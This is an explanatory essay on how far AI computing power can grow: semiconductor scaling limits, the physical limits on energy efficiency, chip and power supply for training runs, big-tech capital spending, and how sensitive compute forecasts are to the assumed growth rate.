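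The dialogue is less fair to Moravec's forecast, because it has him predict human-level AI around 2010, which was his date for a $10 million machine. In 1998 he argued that nobody would use such an expensive machine to imitate one person when it could be running physical simulations, and that AI research would have to wait for cheaper hardware. In *Mind Children*, he expected machines to surpass people in every important way within about fifty years, or by around 2038.

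Moravec also had evidence that AI improves as researchers get faster computers. In his experience, a robot needed a million instructions a second to follow a white line and 100 million to follow a road. Programs that read printed text improved similarly, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed about 100 million instructions a second. AI's progress since then fits his general claim fairly well. But it doesn't justify predicting when human-level AI will arrive from when a computer will match the brain's speed, because that speed is an estimate of what it takes to run a mind, and building one may take far more computation.

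Moravec partly allowed for this. He expected manufacturers to train their robots' programs on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside the robot, then copy the result. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A computer running at 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's estimate for the human brain, would need about 160,000 years for this training, and one 1,000 times as fast would still need about 160 years.

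## What limits further improvement in chips?

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors made chips denser, faster and more energy-efficient. Shrinking them still fits more on a chip, but it no longer brings the other gains, and each step takes more money and research than the last.

### Dennard scaling

A transistor is a switch. Enough voltage on its gate lets current flow through a channel of silicon, and without that voltage the channel blocks it. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, in a paper that National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reprints. If the voltage falls in the same proportion, a shrink by a factor of 1.4 has these effects:

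1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. The gate's capacitance *C*, the charge it stores per volt, falls by a factor of 1.4.
3. The energy of one switch is proportional to *CV*². With the voltage *V* also down by 1.4, this energy falls by a factor of about 2.8.
4. The transistor can switch 1.4 times as often.
5. Each transistor therefore uses half as much power (1.4/2.8), and twice as many transistors use the same power per unit of area as before.

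This result is called Dennard scaling. In practice, chips still got hotter. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) explains that processor clocks sped up by about a factor of two per generation, rather than the 1.4 that Dennard scaling predicts, because designers also split the work into shorter steps. Power per unit of area rose 30-fold.

Leakage then stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the chip slows down. Some current still leaks through below the threshold, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross. The voltage scale of this effect is *kT*/*q*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *q* the charge of an electron. At room temperature this is about 26 millivolts, however small the transistor is.

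According to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering a transistor's threshold voltage by 100 millivolts makes a hot chip leak about ten times as much current. Cutting the threshold from 300 to 214 millivolts, one step of Dennard scaling, would therefore raise each transistor's leakage about sevenfold. At the 90-nanometre generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage had become a significant part of total power, so lowering the voltages further would have made the next generation use more power for the same performance.

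The insulating layer under the gate also leaked. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the layer's minimum thickness at about seven atoms, below which a significant current leaks through. In 2007 manufacturers switched to insulators such as hafnium oxide, but this did not solve the problem with the threshold voltage.

If the voltage stays fixed, the energy a transistor uses each time it switches falls by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.8. A generation of chips that is twice as dense and 1.4 times as fast then produces twice as much heat per unit of area. Manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds because they couldn't remove that heat.

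### What replaced it

Chip makers first turned to adding more processor cores. In measurements by Dennard and colleagues, energy per operation varied with the 2.5th power of voltage, so going from 1 volt to 0.8 cuts the energy per operation by 43%. The lower voltage slows the chip, but two slow cores can replace one fast one if the work can be split between them. They projected that, with a modest cut in voltage, two generations of shrinking would allow four times as many processors for the same power, each 32% faster. Lowering the voltage is mostly a one-time gain, because performance drops sharply as the supply voltage nears the transistors' threshold voltage. After that, the number of cores can grow only as fast as transistor density does.

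Specialised circuits save the energy that a general-purpose processor uses to determine its next operation. For example, the first tensor cores, introduced in 2017, each did 64 multiply-add operations per clock cycle. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), an analysis for Epoch AI, gives an idea of how much overhead is left. An H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip still uses about ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare multiplier needs. Designers can remove this overhead only once, and a chip without any of it could do little besides multiply.

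Shorter number formats are also close to exhausted, as the change from 32 bits to 4 has already used most of the possible gain.

Advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon to work as one chip, has more room to improve. A lithography machine, which prints the circuit patterns, can expose only a limited area at once, and the H100 (814 square millimetres) nearly fills it. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large pieces. *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the numbers* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026) reports that the manufacturer TSMC is producing packages 5.5 times the size of one exposure, with over 98% of them usable. A whole wafer has roughly sixteen times the area of such a package. But a larger package mainly speeds up communication between the pieces. The buyer still has to pay for the silicon and power, so operations per dollar grow much less than operations per package.

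Engineers could also build transistors in many layers, but each layer needs its own passes through the factory's machines. If every pass has a 1% chance of ruining the chip, ten passes leave about 90% of chips working and a hundred leave about 37%.

### Density and memory now

Zhang put the doubling time of transistor density at more than three years in 2022, and found that a curve with a steadily falling growth rate fitted the record better than an exponential. TSMC's plans imply even slower growth. Its current generation, N2, went into volume production at the end of 2025. The next full generation, A14, is due in 2028, a date the company confirmed in July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Mass production of A14 process slated for 2028* (2026). TSMC promises over 20% more logic density than N2, and Hardwareluxx's *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* reports 25% over an improved version of N2. If A14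 arrives in mid-2028, density will have grown by 7% to 9% a year, a rate that doubles it every eight to ten years.

Two variants should follow in 2029. A13 shrinks chips by about 6%, and A12, which TSMC (2026) announced in April, supplies power through the back of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that another process, A16, has slipped to 2027, and that TSMC does not plan to use High-NA lithography machines, the newest tools for printing finer patterns, before 2030. These are one company's targets, and it may beat or miss them, but TSMC leads the industry and has little reason to understate its progress.

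On-chip memory has shrunk even less. Hardwareluxx gives density gains of 6%, 11% and 28% for the three successive steps from TSMC's 2020 generation to A14. These compound to 51% in eight years, so a designer who wants to keep more data beside the arithmetic circuits has to devote a growing share of the chip to memory.

Fetching data from outside the chip is slow and uses energy. For the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed grew by 69% a year from 2007 to 2025 and memory bandwidth by 30%. The number of operations a chip can do for each byte it fetches therefore rose by 30% a year, or more than a hundredfold over the period.

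Whether this matters depends on how often a job reuses its data. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations on 3*n*² numbers, counting the result, so each number is used in about 2*n*/3 operations. Large matrices can keep the arithmetic units busy, but only if they get 30% larger every year. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers uses each matrix entry only once, so it speeds up only as fast as the memory does.

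The gap is wider for energy. According to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes roughly 500 times as much energy as using it once.

### How far are chips from the physical limit?

Erasing one bit of information turns two possible states into one, and the lost entropy has to leave as heat. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this heat is at least

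*kT* ln 2 ≈ 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

at a room temperature of 300 kelvin. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is *kT* without the ln 2, but their ranges are wide enough for this not to matter.) Switching a logic gate on a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, at least 35,000 times the bound.

Conventional chips can't get near it. A switch that only just met Landauer's bound would often flip by accident, and reliability needs ten to a hundred times as much energy. Wires also have to charge and discharge, and their capacitance per unit of length hasn't fallen meaningfully in one or two decades. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the lowest possible energy of a 4-bit operation as the sum of two costs:

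energy = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²).

The estimate uses a range for every input, such as 30 to 3,000 switches per operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. With every input at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, each of the two components of energy use comes to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, so one joule would power about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. Random draws from the ranges gave a lower central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, because in each draw the larger component makes up most of the total.

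To compare this with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, Ho and colleagues assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses sixteen times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That leaves a possible 207-fold gain. One standard deviation either way is a factor of five, which gives a range of 41 to about 1,040. The choice of conversion rule matters nearly as much, because halving the bits on real chips usually only doubles the speed, and that rule would put the remaining gain at about 840-fold.

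The table shows how many years the 207-fold gain and its range would take at different rates of improvement, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The first two rates are long-term trends. The third comes from comparing the H100 with Nvidia's 2025 B300, both in 8-bit arithmetic. The last is based on TSMC's target of a 2.3-fold gain from its N3P process to A12, a step I assume takes about five years.

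| Efficiency trend | Doubling time | Years to a 41-fold gain | Years to 207-fold | Years to 1,040-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest Nvidia chips, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 1.6 years | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| GPUs, 32-bit, over 15 years | 2.7 years | 15 | 21 | 27 |
| H100 to B300, 8-bit | 5.6 years | 30 | 43 | 56 |
| TSMC's target for logic circuits | 4.2 years | 22 | 32 | 42 |

The central date could be anywhere from 2034 to 2065. The first trend includes one-time gains from the arrival of 16-bit circuits and tensor cores. The third trend doesn't include these gains, but it is based on a single pair of chips. Progress may therefore slow long before chips reach the limit.

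The limit also caps how much computation a dollar can buy. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so chips could get much cheaper before electricity became the main cost. But even if chips were free, a dollar of electricity at that price would power at most about 10²² 16-bit operations at the estimated limit. That is some 2,200 times what an H100 delivers per dollar today, including its purchase price. Growth of 41% to 49% a year in computation per dollar would reach that maximum in about two decades, so a forecast that extends such growth to 2060 depends on cheaper electricity or a different kind of hardware.

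### Research and factories

Chip makers have kept density growing by doing more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by about 7% a year to keep the pace steady. If it stopped growing, and each improvement still made the next one harder to the same degree, the yearly growth rate of density would halve in about fifteen years. Because chip sales pay for the research, a fall in sales could slow down the technology as well as reduce the number of chips.

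Factories have become more expensive too. TSMC's Fab 18, which began operating in 2020, cost about $17 billion, or one five-thousandth of annual world output. If the cost of a leading factory doubles every four years and the world economy doubles every 25, then in about 2079 one factory will cost as much as the world produces in a year.

That date is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The consulting firm McKinsey found that costs grew by 13% a year between 2001 and 2014, which would move the date to about 2110. The calculation also seems to compare factory costs that include inflation with economic growth that doesn't. Adding 2% inflation to world output gives about 2088 with the original, faster cost growth and about 2134 with McKinsey's rate.

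The crossing will never happen, since nobody would spend even 1% of world output on one factory, a level the original figures reach in 2047. Factory costs therefore can't keep growing at this rate, but chips might keep improving even if that growth stops. Expensive factories also make more and better chips, so the cost per chip has risen much less. The difficulty comes when the industry can no longer afford the next factory, because factories don't scale down well. The most advanced lithography machines, for example, make their light by hitting droplets of tin with a powerful laser, and a laser half as strong would give no usable light. Smaller factories are possible, but they produce less per dollar.

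### Can other kinds of hardware take over?

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that erase information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, and could in principle recover most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate, and say they are very hard to build in conventional digital circuits. They also left out optical connections, which carry data as light and don't need to charge a long wire, and designs that compute inside the memory. Both are meant to reduce the energy used to move data, which in today's chips is far greater than the energy used for arithmetic.

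Another possibility, which Dennard and colleagues considered, is to run chips at low temperatures, where leakage falls and the voltage can be reduced. But cooling can't bring the total energy needed to erase a bit below Landauer's bound at room temperature. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, erasing a bit releases about a quarter as much heat, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 2.9 joules to move each joule of that heat back to room temperature, which brings the total back up to the room-temperature bound.

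According to Zhang, Jonathan Koomey, for whom the efficiency trend is named, thinks the trend is limited by human cleverness rather than physics. The history since 2005 partly supports him, because designers found large gains after Dennard scaling ended. It is weaker evidence for his view over the next twenty years, because several of those gains can't be repeated and the proposed replacements have no record of growth to extrapolate from.

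Announced manufacturing improvements allow a rough estimate of how much new ideas would have to contribute. By Hardwareluxx's figures, A14 will switch 14% faster than the improved N2 at the same power and fit 25% more transistors in the same area. Together these would raise speed per unit of area by about 43%, or 15% a year, if the design stays the same and the chip can shed the extra heat. Over ten years, that rate would give a fourfold gain, while the 41% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit performance per dollar would give a 31-fold gain. To match that, better designs, packaging and lower prices would have to supply the remaining factor of eight.

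## How long can spending, chip supply and electricity keep growing?

Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If present rates continued and runs stopped getting longer, a single run would need about a quarter of the world's AI computing power by 2030 and all of it by around 2032. Growth could slow sooner, because in 2026 the companies that buy most of the chips began spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

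### One run's share of the world's chips

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending and more chips per run rather than from better chips. Developers could add chips quickly because training had used only a tiny part of the world's supply.

The supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than it did in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 had set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024. These figures don't include Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, because the company had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. The computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Sales growth could therefore pick up again, though one quarter is weak evidence.

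If runs stay the same length and the supply of working chips grows as fast as sales, a run's share of the supply after *t* years is

starting share × (5 / 2.5)ᵗ.

The share of the world's AI chips that a training run needs doubles every year. Starting from 1%, a run would need every AI chip in the world after 6.6 years. A starting share of 1% is realistic, since training Grok 4 in 100 days would have taken about 146,000 H100s, and about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025.

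No developer will get every chip. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) guesses that the best-equipped company might hold a third of the chip supply and use 80% of that for one training run, or about 26% of the total. The table shows how long the share used by one run would take to grow from 1% to 26%.

| Growth in training compute | Growth in chip supply | Run length | Growth in share | Years to 26% | Years to 100% |
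|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 2.5× a year | Constant | 2.0× a year | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| 4× | 2.5× | Constant | 1.6× | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| 6× | 2.5× | Constant | 2.4× | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 5× | 1.5× | Constant | 3.3× | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 1.53× longer each year | 1.3× | 12 | 17 |

The last row assumes that runs keep getting longer at the past rate. A longer run gets more operations from the same chips, so growth in run length has offset much of the need for runs to take a larger share of the supply. But runs may reach their longest sensible length around 2027. If run length grew for one more year and then stayed constant, a run would reach a 26% share after 5.3 years.

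Developers could also move chips from experiments to the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending on computation in 2024. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its rival MiniMax. OpenAI could therefore have made its final runs several times larger without buying more chips, but this would have been a one-time increase and would have left fewer chips for working out what to train next.

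### The 2024 estimate for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, the rate it measured at the time. The largest training runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to 2 × 10²⁹.

In the study, Epoch AI estimated four separate limits on the size of a training run. For each limit, it gave every uncertain input a range, drew many random combinations of values and calculated the largest run that each combination would allow. It linked some of the inputs because heavy investment in chips would probably come with heavy investment in power.

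| Ceiling | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Supply behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | Delays that more chips can't remove |

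Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. The power estimate compares what such a run needs with what one company could get:

1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With servers and cooling, each chip needed 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts.
2. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power it needs by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by two and a longer run by three, or 24 in all.
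3. The run therefore needs about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or around 6 gigawatts.
4. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts, which would reach 90 by 2030 at 15% growth a year. Other uses would take 60, which leaves 30 for AI.
5. One run could use 26% of that, or about 8 gigawatts.

The 30 gigawatts in step 4 is the difference between two larger numbers, so it depends heavily on how fast total capacity grows. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, AI would get about 12 gigawatts and one run about 3. At 20% growth, AI would get 61 gigawatts and one run 16.

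Any faster growth would also have exceeded the central estimate. At the fivefold annual rate Epoch AI now reports, training compute would have reached 7.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP after the same six years, almost four times the level the study considered probably possible.

Data is the least certain of the four ceilings. Training compute is roughly six times a model's number of parameters (the values it learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Epoch AI assumed that developers would use 20 tokens for each parameter, so

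largest run = 6 × tokens² / 20.

*Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 online essay, argues that 20 tokens per parameter is far too low for sparse models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. It puts the best ratio for a very sparse model at about 240 tokens for each parameter in use. Replacing 20 with 240 divides the data ceiling by twelve and lowers the bottom of its range to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only ten times the training compute of Grok 4.

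That ceiling is less restrictive than it looks. Sparse models get better results from the same computation, and developers can repeat the same text about five times with little loss. They can also train on model-generated text. Epoch AI left such text out of its ceiling, but estimated that generating it might take about as much computation as training on it, which would double the computation needed for a run.

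Latency can limit the size of a training run because a model must process one batch of data and update its parameters before it starts the next. If a run used data centres across the United States, the signals for each update might take 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in 300 days. With 60 million tokens in a batch, that is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so latency is unlikely to be the limit before 2030.

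### Power and chips in late 2026

Training compute has so far stayed above the study's trend. Fourfold growth would have brought the largest run to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the summer of 2025, but Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶.

Power for AI has grown quickly too. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Their combined power would be at least a third of the amount the study allowed for all AI in the United States in 2030, although some of it may be in other countries. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts.

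However, a company can't easily put all its power into one run. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and serving customers each take about a third of AI's power, while the 2024 study assumed that one run would get 80%. A third of 12 gigawatts is 4 gigawatts, less than the 6 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. Whether OpenAI could do such a run soon after 2027 therefore depends on how much other work it would give up.

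Computing power at the largest data centres is growing more slowly than training compute, which grows about fivefold a year. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, equivalent to growing 3.3-fold a year. Developers could still match the fivefold trend at one site while their training runs were also getting about 1.5 times longer each year. Once run length stops growing, they will have to spread runs over several sites or accept slower growth in training compute.

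Announced plans suggest that the computing power of the largest data centre may grow more slowly than a doubling every seven months. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site in November 2026, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Doubling every seven months would bring the largest site to about 6 million by January 2028, but Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by then. Another company could still build something larger, but it would have to work quickly, because a gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build.

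Electricity networks take longer to expand. According to the 2024 study, new power plants in the United States waited about five years for a grid connection, and transmission lines took about ten years to build and often met political opposition. Transformers could take two years to arrive. Developers can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but gas plants may need new pipelines. Companies can avoid some of these delays by generating power at the data centre.

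Delays are already holding back some spending. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries". The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes continuing shortages of advanced chips and data-centre power across the industry.

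Chip production looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. According to the study, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million. Buyers had received about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that total grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach 100 million in autumn 2027. Even at 38% a year, it would reach 100 million by the end of 2030.

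Memory could still slow this growth. In 2024, one analyst firm expected production of high-bandwidth memory to grow by 45% a year until 2028, and the manufacturer SK Hynix expected demand to grow by 60%. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year while memory production grows 1.45 times, each unit of memory has to serve 1.7 times as much computing power as the year before. Manufacturers achieved much of the earlier growth by converting production lines for ordinary memory. AI chips already use more than 90% of high-bandwidth memory, so more supply will have to come from new factories or further cuts to ordinary memory production.

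### Who pays for it?

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again concluded that present trends could continue to the end of the decade. It listed chip and energy shortages, tighter regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. Their plans for the full year total $720 billion to $740 billion. This spending has been hard to predict even a few months ahead. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

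Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle grew by about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while the cash from their operations grew by only 23% a year. If these trends continue, spending will exceed that cash from around the third quarter of 2026. The companies will then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their investment at the same rate.

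Spending overtook operating cash flow at the predicted time. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta spent $45.2 billion more in that quarter than their operations brought in. A year earlier, they had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion. Spending at Alphabet and Meta overtook operating cash flow before 2027, the year Epoch AI's trends for them had suggested.

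Borrowing can cover the gap for a while, but the gap widens quickly. If spending and cash from operations start equal and grow at these rates, the companies will need outside money for 28% of their investment after one year, 48% after two and 62% after three. All five are still profitable, since accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life, and profitable companies can usually borrow. They sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

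Investors have become less patient. Love and Soper (2026), in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, report that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results. Growth in its advertising business had slowed, as it had at Amazon. Even so, Alphabet expects to invest significantly more in 2027. Bank of America estimates, according to LaC News24, that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion that year. That would be about 60% more than the four companies plan for 2026, compared with recent growth of 70%. A large data centre takes two years to build, so a cut in spending on new sites in 2027 would mainly reduce the computing power available in 2029.

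OpenAI's plans also point to somewhat slower growth. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. But if its "low double-digit" forecast for 2027 means 12 gigawatts, its electricity capacity will grow 2.5 times a year from 2025 to 2027, compared with three times a year over the previous two years. Because chips also improved over those two years, its computing power grew roughly fourfold a year. With the same rate of chip improvement, computing power would grow about 3.3 times a year through 2027.

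The leading companies also will not be able to outgrow the rest of the industry for long by taking a larger share of the world's chips. In an example by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's computing power also quadrupled every year.

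Total investment would then have to grow by a factor of 2.7 each year (4 / 1.49), even if chips kept improving at the recent rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of today's world output. Epoch AI argues that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### The case for a slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* works out what happens when spending on the largest training systems stops growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips with a combined speed of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. By the essay's estimate, the company's site in Abilene, Texas, would reach about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 2026. That is roughly 160 times as fast after four years, or a 3.55-fold increase each year.

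Much of this growth came from higher spending. The essay puts the cost of a leading training system, including buildings and power, at $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. If costs kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The essay calls $140 billion "borderline plausible" but says it is doubtful that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become far more capable.

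If spending then stays level, a new system is faster than the last only because chips have become better value. The essay uses an improvement of 1.4 times a year, so the doubling time for computing speed rises from under seven months to about two years. Systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. Another 2,000-fold gain would take

ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years,

or until about 2050.

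Newer measurements imply a slightly shorter wait. At Epoch AI's rate of a factor of 1.49 a year, the second 2,000-fold gain takes 19 years, or between 15 and 25 years across the 90% interval around that rate.

One commenter objected that the essay treats chip makers' profit margins as fixed, although they could fall once spending levels off. The essay's author answered that avoidable margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing them would save 2.8 years, and it could happen only once. The commenter also estimated growth from production. If chip output rises 30% a year and chips improve 20% a year, available computation grows by a factor of 1.56 a year, and the second 2,000-fold gain takes 17 years.

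A stronger reply is that spending may not level off in 2028. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. The May figure is more than the nearly $40 billion a year it was spending on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter. A developer whose revenue covers its computing costs can expand without relying entirely on investors. But serving the customers who bring in that revenue uses chips that could otherwise train new models.

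The amounts in the essay have also become less extraordinary. Amazon alone plans to invest $220 billion in 2026, and Finance.ua reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres. A $140 billion training system in 2028 now looks affordable for several companies. A $770 billion system would cost slightly more than the combined 2026 investment of the four largest spenders.

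Society could also decide to spend a much larger share of its income on AI. According to the 2024 study, the world pays workers about $60 trillion a year, so AI that could replace even a fraction of that labour might justify investing trillions. But this higher spending would only delay the slowdown. If developers raised spending on a system tenfold, from $140 billion to $1.4 trillion, they would gain as much computing speed as 6.8 years of progress at 1.4 times a year, but they would have to raise spending again to keep the old pace.

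Price-performance could also improve more slowly once spending growth slows. If it followed Wright's law with an exponent of 0.44, as recent figures for AI chips imply, and yearly spending stayed flat, computation per dollar would rise only about sevenfold in 22 years. At a steady 1.4 times a year, it would rise about 1,600-fold. The sevenfold figure is only an illustration, but Epoch AI measured the essay's rate of 1.4 while chip spending was rising, so that rate may not hold once spending stops growing.

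## How far does a conclusion move when the assumed growth rate changes?

Suppose a calculation needs a million times as many operations as anyone can perform today. The gap between the requirement and the computing budget is six orders of magnitude (OOM). If the budget grows by *g* OOM a year, it closes a gap of *D* OOM in

*D* / *g* years.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grows by 0.17 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. At that rate, a six-OOM gap in 2026 would take about 35 years to close, until around 2061. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models grows by 0.70 OOM a year, and at that rate the same gap would close in about nine years. If better methods also lower the requirement, their yearly gain in OOM adds to the growth rate *g*.

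### Errors in the gap and errors in the rate

An error of one OOM in the requirement moves the date by 1/*g* years. That is 5.9 years at 0.17 OOM a year and 1.4 years at 0.70. An error in today's budget has the same effect. If a forecaster assumes 40% utilisation and the machines achieve only 20%, the budget is 0.30 OOM too high, and at the slower rate the gap closes 1.8 years later than forecast.

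A small percentage error in the growth rate changes the wait by about the same percentage. If growth turns out 10% lower than 0.17 OOM a year, the six-OOM gap takes 39 years to close instead of 35, or 11% longer. The effects of larger errors are less symmetrical. Halving the rate doubles the wait, but raising it by half shortens the wait by only a third.

Errors in the growth rate and in the computation requirement can be compared as percentages. If the gap between available and required computation is six orders of magnitude, an error of one order of magnitude in the requirement is 17% of the gap, so it shifts the date about as much as a 17% error in the growth rate. If the gap is 25 orders of magnitude, the same error is only 4% of it. The growth rate therefore matters more for distant targets, unless their requirements are also much less certain.

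Across Epoch AI's 90% interval for performance per dollar, 36% to 66% a year, the wait for six OOM runs from 45 years down to 27. A forecaster who instead fixes the date and asks how large the budget will be gets a much wider range, because the error compounds:

| Yearly growth | Gain in 10 years | Gain in 20 years | Wait for six OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 22× | 470× | 45 years |
| 49% | 54× | 2,900× | 35 years |
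| 66% | 160× | 25,000× | 27 years |

The highest growth rate gives about seven times as much computation as the lowest after ten years, and 54 times as much after twenty, in 2046. The same two rates give a date range of 2053 to 2071, which sounds like a usable forecast. How large the uncertainty looks therefore depends on whether the question is about a date or a budget.

The choice of years can matter more than the statistical interval. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 were 23% better value on average than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91% better value than those bought in 2024. A gain of six orders of magnitude would take 67 years at the first rate and 21 years at the second.

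### When fast growth ends partway

A single rate is often the wrong assumption. Higher spending accounts for about 0.54 of the 0.70 OOM a year in training compute, so if spending stopped growing, only the 0.17 from better value would be left. With growth at *g*₁ for the first *t* years and *g*₂ after that, the wait is

*t* + (*D* − *g*₁*t*) / *g*₂,

provided the first phase doesn't close the whole gap.

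If the gap is again six OOM and growth is fast from 2026 to 2030, those four years close 4 × 0.70 = 2.8 OOM. The remaining 3.2 OOM take another 19 years at 0.17 OOM per year, so the total wait is about 23 years.

| Assumed growth | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 OOM a year throughout | 35 years | 2061 |
| 0.70 until 2028, then 0.17 | 29 years | 2055 |
| 0.70 until 2030, then 0.17 | 23 years | 2049 |
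| 0.70 until 2032, then 0.17 | 17 years | 2043 |
| 0.70 throughout | 9 years | 2035 |

Each extra year of fast growth brings the date forward by *g*₁/*g*₂ − 1, or about 3.1 years. A simple average of the two rates, 0.435 OOM a year, would hide this effect. It gives a wait of 14 years instead of 23 because it weights the two phases equally, although the slow phase lasts much longer.

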